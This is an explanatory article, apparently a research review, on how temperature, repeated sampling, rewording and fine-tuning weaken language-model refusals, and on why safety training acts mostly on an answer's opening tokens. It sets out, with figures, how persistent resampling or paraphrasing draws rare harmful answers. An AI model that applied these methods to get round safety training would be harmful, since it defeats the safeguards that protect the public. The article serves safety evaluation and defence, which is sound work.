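Fine-tuning, the further training many developers use to adapt a model to their own purposes, can also matter more than temperature. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions with no safety-related questions. They trained five versions of each model on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests at T = 0 and T = 0.7.

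In every case, the fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased it slightly but consistently for the Llama models and made no discernible difference for the Mistral ones. Even for Llama, results varied enough between versions that the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped heavily. In the most extreme case, Llama models with the same training data and amount of training fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests at T = 0.7, depending on the seed. A researcher who tested only one version could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about temperature.

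This was also a weak test of temperature. At T = 0.7 the distribution is sharper than the model's own, and Fraser and colleagues used min-p with a fraction of 0.1. If the software applied temperature first, a complying token could be sampled only if it had at least 20% of the top token's probability at T = 1. The experiment could change the outcome when refusing and complying had similar probabilities, but it could not bring back a complying opening that training had strongly suppressed.

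*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that the failure rate of Gemma-3N-E4B, a small Google model, was about 5.5% at T = 0 and rose steadily with temperature. However, the study contrasts failures with "safe and coherent" answers, so some failures may be incoherent rather than harmful.

### Why decisions flip while averages barely move

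The flip rate can rise while average compliance stays level if new refusals on some prompts offset lost refusals on others. Suppose a model receives ten harmful prompts. Under greedy decoding, it always refuses eight and always complies with two, so it complies 20% of the time and never flips. At a higher temperature, it complies 5% of the time with each of the eight and 80% of the time with each of the two. Average compliance is still 20%. But with five answers per prompt, each of the eight has a 23% chance of flipping and each of the two has a 67% chance, so the average flip rate is 32%.

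In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy decoding and an average of 984 at T = 2. The net loss of 35 combines about 75 lost refusals, including a dozen that turned into broken text, with about 40 new refusals of prompts that the model had answered under greedy decoding. The model therefore lost 7% of its refusals but refused 14% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, so its refusals were more stable than its answers to harmful prompts.

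Across all seven models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 83.2% under greedy decoding to 79.7% at T = 2. The drop was about 1 point for Gemma-4-12B and almost 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B. These changes are smaller than the preservation figures might suggest, because preservation counts only the refusals lost at higher temperature, not those gained.

Raising the temperature also leads to more refusals of harmless prompts. Qwen3.8-27B answered 94.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest under greedy decoding and 82.8% at T = 2. Broken text made up at most 7.2% of any group of answers in the experiment, so at least 4 percentage points of that decline must be new refusals. Raising the temperature for more variety may make a model slightly less safe and slightly less willing to help.

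Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked more closely at how results varied across prompts. They tested older Llama 2 models on 100 harmful prompts, sampling 49 answers per prompt at each of 51 decoding settings, with temperatures up to 2. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the chance that a single answer was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, harmful answers became less likely on many prompts, but more prompts went from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small chance.

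The smaller Llama 2 7B Chat showed a more noticeable rise in its average, so the average does not always stay level. It does so only when enough previously answered prompts become refusals to offset the refusals that are lost. A model that refuses every harmful prompt under greedy decoding has no answered prompts to turn into refusals, so any flip lowers its refusal rate. The average should therefore be most sensitive to temperature in models that start by refusing every harmful prompt, unless their refusals are also firmer.

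The average is the right measure for estimating how much harmful text a service would produce if many people each asked once. It is a poor guide to what happens on a particular prompt or to the risk from someone who can ask again.

### Broken text, judges and hardware

Broken text can distort the results in either direction, depending on how a study counts it. Howard and colleagues count it as a lost refusal in their preservation figures but exclude it from their count of prompts with at least one non-refusal. The choice matters most for Qwen3.8-27B, where 7.2% of the answers to one group of WildJailbreak prompts were broken at T = 2. Broken text probably explains much of this model's low preservation, but it cannot explain all of it, because the share of prompts with a coherent non-refusal doubled between T = 1 and T = 2.

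The results for Llama-3.1-8B come from p-less sampling, the truncation rule that replaced its unusable default. They therefore show what the model can do at T = 2 with suitable software. Someone who changed only the temperature and kept the defaults would lose the refusals and almost all other usable output.

Judges are another source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues give a simple formula for its effect. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected measured share is

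TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of other answers that it wrongly labels harmful. They use the formula to show that two equally safe systems can appear different if the judge makes different errors on each.

The same problem can arise when one model runs at two temperatures. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful at both T = 1 and T = 2, and the judge catches 90% of them. If unfamiliar wording at T = 2 raises the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 4%, the measured harmful share rises from 2.8% to 5.7% solely because of the judge's errors.

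A crude judge can produce far larger errors than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times at T = 0.8. For every request, at least one answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%. Manual inspection put the rate at about 42%.

The panel used by Howard and colleagues is much better than keyword matching, and its known errors tend towards overcounting refusals, which would make the reported losses slightly too small. However, the 50 answers that people checked came from a mixture of decoding methods and excluded broken text, so the check does not show whether the panel is equally accurate at every temperature.

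The flips at T = 0 in Larsen's results come from the hardware. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but graphics processors add numbers in an order that can depend on which other requests they are handling. Because of rounding, a different order can change the logits slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from it.

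Greedy answers to the same prompt often differ between runs. Larsen found that all five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 12% and 58% of greedy answers repeated exactly from one run to another. However, the refusal label changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, with nearly equal numbers changing in each direction.

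Larsen's main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added some noise because it ran at its default temperature of 1 and could label the same answer differently on different occasions. Among prompts whose five greedy answers were identical, it gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, but only 1 of 643 with Llama. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the overall flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This may also have removed some real flips, because judges are most likely to disagree about borderline answers.

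The flip rate at T = 0 is a rough estimate of the noise. Subtracting it from the average at T = 1 leaves about 12 points instead of 19. The subtraction is not exact, because sampling and noise can both affect the same prompt, but most of the increase with temperature is probably real.

### Large, reasoning and closed models

The models in these experiments are mostly small. The largest has 27 billion parameters in Howard and colleagues' work, 13 billion in Chouldechova and colleagues' and 12 billion in Larsen's. There is no sign in the results that size alone makes refusals robust to temperature, but a comparison of a few models from different families is weak evidence about much larger ones.

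Reasoning is a more important gap. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but Howard and colleagues turned this off in the five newer models that offer it. With reasoning on, flattening would affect every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. This might lead the model away from a refusal it would otherwise have given, but the reasoning might also give it more chances to recognise a harmful request. There appear to be no published measurements of which effect is stronger.

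Closed models are hard to test at different temperatures because many don't let users change the setting. GPT-5.1 and later versions accept a temperature only with reasoning turned off, according to *temperature parameter not supported in gpt*, a help page from the evaluation software company Braintrust.

Closed models are still inconsistent at a fixed setting. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested whether adversarial tasks could compromise coding agents, which are models that write and run code, and repeated each case four times. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed outcomes in 132 of 824 cases (about 16%), and GPT-5.5 in 126 of 827 (about 15%). Small differences can accumulate over the many steps an agent takes with tools, so these rates are not directly comparable with flip rates for single answers. They do show that an apparently safe outcome can change on another run, even in a recent commercial model.

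There is also a gap in the evidence on disguised requests, which people often use to get harmful answers. Larsen used plain requests, as did Howard and colleagues in their largest collection, WildJailbreak. If a disguise brings the probabilities of refusing and complying closer together, temperature should affect the outcome more, as it does for borderline prompts. But if the disguise already gets a harmful answer under greedy decoding, flattening the distribution could make the model refuse more often.

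## How repeated sampling exposes rare harmful answers

Raising the temperature is one way to get an unlikely answer out of a model, and asking again is another. Suppose that each answer to a harmful request has the same small chance p of being harmful, whatever the other answers were. All n answers are then harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

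In the earlier example with a logit gap of 7, the probability of compliance was about 0.09% at T = 1 and 2.9% at T = 2. At either temperature, sampling repeatedly raises the chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

| Answers sampled | Chance of a harmful answer, T = 1 (p = 0.0009) | Chance of a harmful answer, T = 2 (p = 0.029) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 94.7% |
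| 1,000 | 59.4% | almost 100% |

Ten answers at T = 2 carry the same risk as about 327 answers at T = 1. In this example, flattening only reduces the number of samples needed to get a harmful answer, and someone willing to sample more can get one without raising the temperature. Repeated sampling has no effect if p is exactly zero, as it is when truncation removes every complying token. It also has no effect under greedy decoding, apart from small differences in output caused by hardware.

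The formula assumes that every attempt starts afresh. Asking again in the same conversation breaks this assumption, because the model's input then includes its earlier refusal. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases from its analysis for this reason.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers at T = 1 to each of 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test collection. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

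| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests Llama-3.1-8B fails on rises from 5 to about 230 without any flattening of its output distribution. Four of the models look almost equally safe when judged on one greedy answer, but after 10,000 samples Llama-3.1-8B has failed on four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B.

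These percentages are the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer per sample would be counted 63% of the time. The remaining requests also have a nonzero chance of producing one. If 10,000 answers to a request contain nothing harmful, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, but the experiment can't measure how far below.

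With so many samples, a judge's rare mistakes can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. With 50 answers per request, it would report a successful jailbreak for 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, an error rate of one in 10,000 would raise that figure to 63%.

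Mistakes by the judge probably don't fully explain the results from Angell and colleagues. If every answer from Olmo-3-7B that was marked harmful were a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate would be about 1 in 50,000. The same rate would give 17.9% for Llama-3.1-8B too, not 74.0%. But a judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's, so some of the difference could still be error. The judge was a small fine-tuned model that scores answers from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer that scored 0.75 began with a legal warning and then offered general steps.

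The 100-answer experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also suggests that repeated sampling exposes rare harmful answers, even though its temperature and truncation settings made the distribution sharper than the model's own. With one answer per request, none of the three automated judges flagged a success. With 100, a fine-tuned classifier flagged at least one success for 80% of requests, and a language model with a detailed scoring guide did so for 50%. Manual inspection gave 42%, closer to the language model's result. The paper does not establish how much of the rise comes from suppressed harmful answers and how much from incoherent text that the judges wrongly counted as successes.

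### Why the share of requests rises slowly

The formula applies to a single request. Using the average p of a whole set of requests overstates how many will fail, because those with a high p fail early and the rest have a much lower p.

For any single request, the chance of having seen no success after n samples falls exponentially with n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that across a collection of requests, the share with no success yet can fall much more slowly, in proportion to n^(−b). This happens if the number of requests with a per-sample success probability of p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. The smaller b is, the more requests have tiny success probabilities and the more slowly the share falls. The same pattern appeared in data from mathematics problems and from attacks on several commercial models.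 Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt in its test succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no long tail of requests with tiny success probabilities.

In an invented collection of requests, the chance p that a single sample is harmful follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.4 and 4. The average p is 9.1%. If every request had that chance, fewer than one in 10,000 would have no harmful answer after 100 samples. With the beta distribution, 26% still have none after 100 samples, and 11% have none after 1,000.

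Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used such a curve to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their data came from attacks, so the fitted curves don't apply to plain requests. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a comparison based on one answer each can rank attacks in the wrong order.

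### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a cheaper way to measure p. The idea is to sample from a stand-in that gives harmful answers more often and then correct for the difference. Their stand-in is an altered, less safe version of the model under test. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the stand-in, the estimate of p is

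(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, P is the answer's probability under the tested model, and Q is its probability under the stand-in. An answer that is a thousand times more likely under the stand-in than under the tested model gets a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the stand-in gives the same harmful answers once in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the stand-in will be harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If we instead drew 500 answers from the tested model, we would see nothing harmful 95% of the time and learn only that the rate is low.

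In the experiments, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of brute-force sampling. It also worked for two faults unrelated to refusal: flattering the user and making up facts.

The method needs a stand-in that can produce every harmful answer the tested model might produce. If it almost never produces some of them, most estimates will be too low, but occasionally one very heavily weighted answer will make an estimate far too high. The method also requires access to the tested model's parameters, so only the company that owns a closed model could use it on that model. The estimate still depends on the judge's decisions about which answers are harmful.

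The smallest estimates were not checked directly. Angell and colleagues report probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, but their brute-force sampling stopped at 10,000 answers, and their comparison left out requests for which that sampling found nothing harmful. Even a count of ten harmful answers in 10,000 is consistent with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The estimates are useful down to about one in 10,000, and below that they depend on the stand-in being good.

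Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also test the effect of wording. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For 100 requests, they then sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to its worst paraphrase. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Choosing the worst of 25 paraphrases favors a large effect, but a persistent user can also try many wordings. Rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer more than doubling the temperature did in the example above, where the probability rose 32-fold.

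### Forecasting from a small test

A company can't test every request that its users will send, and it doesn't know most of them in advance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk among tens of thousands of requests from a test of 100 to 1,000. Each request has its own p, which they call its elicitation probability. They forecast three quantities:

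- The worst-query risk is the highest p among n requests.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose p is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of n requests once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the repeated-sampling formula with a different p for each request.

All three depend mostly on the few requests with the highest p, and a small test may contain none of those. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type for a transformed probability, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring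 above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore shrinks −log p for the worst request by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 100,000. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. The forecast −log p is then 9.6 for 10,000 requests, which is a p of about 7 in 100,000, and 8.0 for 100,000 requests, which is a p of about 3 in 10,000.

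To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method by forecasting the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which can be calculated without sampling any answers. They covered 19 chemical and biological topics. For comparison, they also tried a log-normal model, which fits all the scores in the test instead of only the highest. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from powers of ten.

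| Quantity | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | about 47-fold | about 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | about 19-fold | about 330-fold |

The method's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which is useful because the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. A few bad misses evidently pull the average error up to 47-fold. The direction of the errors is also fairly reassuring, since the method underestimated the worst-query risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

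Checking for one fixed sentence is a poor way to measure harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. The forecasts for the worst request were off by only about 1.5-fold on average, partly because many of these probabilities were large, which leaves less room for error. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

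The main assumption is that future requests resemble the tested ones. This will often be false in the cases that matter most, because people trying to misuse a model change their requests when they fail. The line is fitted to ten points, so it can also shift depending on which requests happened to be in the test set. The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test, and nobody has checked whether the same line holds for billions of requests.

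### How many samples a safety test needs

Many safety tests take one answer per request. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often the label for one answer matches the majority label for five answers.

| Answers sampled | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

At T = 0, one answer is enough to agree with the majority of all five more than 97% of the time. At T = 0.3 it takes three, and at T = 0.7 and T = 1 three are too few. Larsen recommends all five at those two temperatures, but the experiment can't show how many they need, because five answers always match their own majority. With the answers from all four temperatures pooled, one answer agreed with the majority of 20 in 92.5% of cases, and ten did so in 97.8%.

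These figures describe what a model usually does. If a model refuses a request four times and complies once, the majority label is "refuse", and a single refusal counts as a correct result. Rare harmful answers require an estimate of how high p could be when a test finds none. With 95% confidence, three refusals in a row rule out only a p above 63%, and ten rule out only a p above 26%. For a larger number of samples n, the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples, all of them refusals.

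Larsen also calculated how many tries it takes to get full compliance. The median was two, and five were enough in 69% of cases. These figures cover only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model that complied at least once in 20 answers. A median of two means that about half of these complied in at least half of their answers, so most of them were not rare failures. With 20 answers per prompt, the experiment would usually miss a failure rate of one in 1,000.

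The same problem limits a finding by Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, that estimates of the failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. The models in that test failed in several percent of answers. For a model that fails once in 10,000 answers, 50 samples would contain no failures 99.5% of the time, giving an estimated failure rate of zero.

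A sensible test would therefore start with a moderate number of samples for every request, then spend the rest of the budget where harmful answers are rare. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a simple estimator of what happens in n attempts, the number of samples for each request should be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2n−1). This is highest when p is 1/(2n), so a forecast of 1,000 attempts should use the most samples on requests with a p near one in 2,000. Because p isn't known beforehand, Kazdan and colleagues keep sampling the requests that look hardest. This clearly helped in simulations, but they could not isolate the benefit in their real data.

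Testers should use the temperature and truncation that users will get, and also the highest temperature that users can set. A high temperature could also serve as a quick screen for weak refusals, but it produces broken text, so testers still need samples at the normal setting to measure the relevant rate of harmful answers.

The answers a judge flags need a second check. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, ten of every eleven flagged answers are false alarms. People can easily check the eleven or so flagged answers in every 10,000. The definition of failure also needs to be clear. In Broadwater's test of 90 prompts at T = 0, Gemma 3N E4B gave about 5,400 harmful answers per 100,000 and GPT-OSS-20B about 1,300. Counting every non-refusal and all broken text as failures raises these rates to about 19,500 and 7,800.

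Researchers testing an attack should also try plain requests the same number of times, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends. Otherwise, some of the attack's apparent success may come from repetition alone.

### Does a one-in-10,000 failure matter?

A rare harmful answer hardly matters for a person who asks only once. Most users never make a harmful request, and one who does will almost certainly get a refusal. It would be odd to call a model unsafe because of an answer this person is so unlikely to see.

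A company, however, answers requests from all its users, so rare failures add up. Angell and colleagues point out that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. The total depends on how many requests are harmful. If a service receives 100 million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a failure rate of one in 10,000 on those harmful requests gives about ten harmful answers a day. Ten recitations of song lyrics would hardly matter, but ten sets of working instructions for a serious weapon would, so the argument from scale is strong only for the gravest harms.

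Persistent misusers are the greater worry because they get far more than their share of the harmful answers. Someone who sends the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer that occurs once in 10,000 tries. Finding that answer is fairly easy, since an automated judge can narrow the results to a handful, but checking whether its instructions work is much harder. Fixing the temperature, as several companies do, doesn't prevent any of this unless the model always gives the same answer.

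How much repeated sampling helps a misuser depends on how they access the model. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can fine-tune it, which may weaken its refusals far more than repeated sampling would. On a hosted service, the company can notice thousands of identical requests, and a separate classifier may check each answer. If that classifier misses one harmful answer in 100, and its misses are unrelated to how rare the answer is, the chance of getting a harmful answer on each try falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. A misuser who tried 10,000 times would then have about a 1% chance of getting one.

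## Why safety training acts mostly on the first words of an answer

Models that refuse a request almost every time can still occasionally give a harmful answer when the request is sampled repeatedly. One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and named the problem shallow safety alignment. They call alignment shallow if training changes a model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of an answer, enough to produce a basic refusal. Further into the answer, the predictions stay close to those of the base model, which was trained only to predict text.

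### Refusals that begin alike

Qi and colleagues tested two small chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test whether these openings matter or are only a habit of wording, they gave the base versions of both models the first words of a refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 labelled harmful.

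| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without these added opening words, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. Starting the answer with five words therefore made a model with no safety training about as safe as one that had it. Text that starts by declining seldom goes on to comply, and a base model learns this pattern. An apology alone works less well, presumably because people apologize before many things other than a refusal.

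This shows that training could make a model look safe by changing only the first words of its answers. Qi and colleagues tested whether this happens by measuring the KL divergence between the trained and base models at each token of harmful answers taken from another model. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer has begun, the trained model predicts the next word much as the base model would.

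The same decline appears in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a per-token divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later on. Training therefore changed the later tokens too, though each by less, and in a long answer their combined divergence can be larger. If an answer had 10 tokens at 1.8 and 190 at 0.5, the opening would contribute 18 to the total and the rest 95.

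Much of the later change is probably about style. The comparison is with a base model, so it includes everything the chat model learned after pretraining, not only refusal. When Bach and colleagues looked for tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model, they found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. There were about 45 such tokens at the start of harmful answers and 30 at the start of harmless ones. From the fifteenth token on, there were about 35 and 25. Some of the decline is therefore not specific to safety, and some of the difference between harmful and harmless text survives well past the opening. (This count compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, which may have added differences of its own.)

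### One small factor

The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Grouping the tokens into an opening and a remainder gives

P(harmful answer) = P(complying opening) × P(harmful rest | complying opening)

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The table shows an invented base model and three ways of training it. The values for T = 2 are calculated as if each factor were a single choice between two tokens.

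| Model | Complying opening | Harmful rest after that opening | Harmful answer, T = 1 | Harmful answer, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Training lowers the opening only | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 2.3% |
| Training lowers both factors | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| Training lowers both, the opening further | 0.1% | 9% | 0.009% | 0.7% |

You can't tell the second model from the third with an ordinary safety test at T = 1, because both give a harmful answer nine times in 10,000. The DPO loss is also the same for both, because it depends only on the probabilities of whole answers. Cutting the first token's probability by a factor of 1,000 lowers the loss as much as cutting the probability of each of 300 tokens by about 2.3%.

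The two models differ once sampling has produced a complying opening. In the second model, the chance of a harmful answer then rises from 0.09% to 90%, because no later token is likely to stop it, so one draw out of perhaps 300 has settled the outcome. In the third model, the chance rises only to 9%.

Qi and colleagues use this to explain why varying the temperature and truncation can produce harmful answers, since random sampling may miss the refusing opening and little else blocks the harmful text. The example supports this only in part. Flattening brings back almost the same share of harmful answers in the second and third models, although only the second is shallow. The effect of temperature depends on how small the whole product is, and very little on how training divides the reduction between the factors. Shallowness is a weakness here because training that stops at the opening misses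 the further reduction seen in the fourth model.

### Why training stops at the opening

Part of the reason is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write refusals for supervised fine-tuning refuse from the first word. It would be odd to start answering a harmful request and then decline, so the data includes few examples of a harmful answer that stops partway through.

RLHF has a similar gap, because it scores answers that the model itself writes. If a model starts to comply in only one of every 10,000 answers to harmful requests, 100,000 training samples of such answers contain about ten that start this way. RLHF therefore has few chances to penalize what the model writes next.

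Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more mathematical explanation, which covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They argue that a base model can already continue a refusal once the opening is fixed, so it predicts the remaining words of a training example well and learns little from them.

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a target token with probability p is −log p, so gradient descent pushes up that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 for a refusing first word that the base model gives a probability of 5%, and 0.01 for a later word that it gives a probability of 99%.

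Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that for any small number ε there is a position t_c in the answer after which the base model gives every next token of the training example a probability close to 1:

p(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

They call this property autoregressive consistency, and they assume it for both refusals and harmful answers. The next step is to bound how much the probabilities can change when the logits change. These sensitivities form a matrix, the softmax Jacobian, which is A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is now the list of probabilities for all tokens. Its eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them can only make their sum smaller. This gives

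‖A‖² = tr(A²) ≤ tr(A) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. With ε = 0.01, ‖A‖ is below 0.15. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the model's parameters, the late probabilities respond to them by less than C√(2ε). The gradient of the loss at late positions is small for the same reason, so the first training step mostly changes the opening.

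The theorem extends this to many steps. Each step may weaken the base model's confidence at late positions slightly, which lets the next step change them a little more. Write ε₀ for the initial value of ε and ε_K for its value after K steps. The recursion that Lyu and colleagues derive then simplifies to

√ε_K ≤ √ε₀ + αs

where s is an upper limit on the total distance that the parameters travel during training, and α is a constant that depends on the model's smoothness. If ε₀ is 0.01 and αs is 0.1, ε_K is at most 0.04, so the late tokens keep a probability of at least 96%. If αs is 0.9, the limit is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. It therefore shows that short training will be shallow, but it can't show that real safety training is short enough.

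### Where the assumption is only roughly true

The assumption itself is a larger problem. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities for 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The researchers accept that this result supports only a weaker version of the assumption.

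The bound is useless when a token has a probability of 0.5. If a single other token has the remaining probability, ‖A‖ is 0.5, the largest value it can have for any softmax. The push on the logit is also 0.5, so a later token with this probability gets about half the push of a very surprising first word. A refusal has many later tokens, and their combined push could easily exceed that of the opening.

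The explanation can still hold if the remaining uncertainty is mostly about wording. After "I'm sorry, but I", a base model may divide its probability between "can't", "cannot" and "won't". Training on one of them produces a real gradient, but it only teaches the model how to word a refusal it was already going to give. At the opening, the gradient changes whether the model refuses. Because nearly all the examples begin alike, they also shift the opening in a consistent direction, while their effect on later wording probably varies with the request. This would fit Bach and colleagues' finding that the later differences are mainly in formatting and common words.

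A result for RLHF-type training makes the same distinction precise. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that when training aims to reduce expected harm, the gradient at position t is a covariance:

Cov(hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here hₜ is the expected harm of the finished answer, given the text up to and including token t, and the second term is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. If "can't" and "won't" both lead to a harmless answer, hₜ is the same for both, and the covariance is zero. Positions after the harm is settled therefore receive no gradient, however uncertain the wording is. Real reward models also score style and helpfulness, so in practice later tokens will receive some gradient.

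Young's result doesn't fully explain why models fail to turn back after a complying opening. Harm is not yet settled at that point because the model could still stop, so a token that begins a retraction would lower hₜ and receive a strong gradient. But a model that almost never samples a complying opening almost never receives that gradient. The full explanation is that refusals provide no further training signal about safety after the opening, and the harmful answers that would provide one are too rare in the training samples.

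Bach and colleagues argue instead that training affects later tokens less because they depend on longer chains of earlier text. This seems less convincing, because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes every position through the same layers, and supervised training compares each token directly with its target. They also argue that early tokens influence all the predictions that follow, so changing the opening can reduce several parts of the loss at once. That is plausible and could be true alongside the explanation from Lyu and colleagues.

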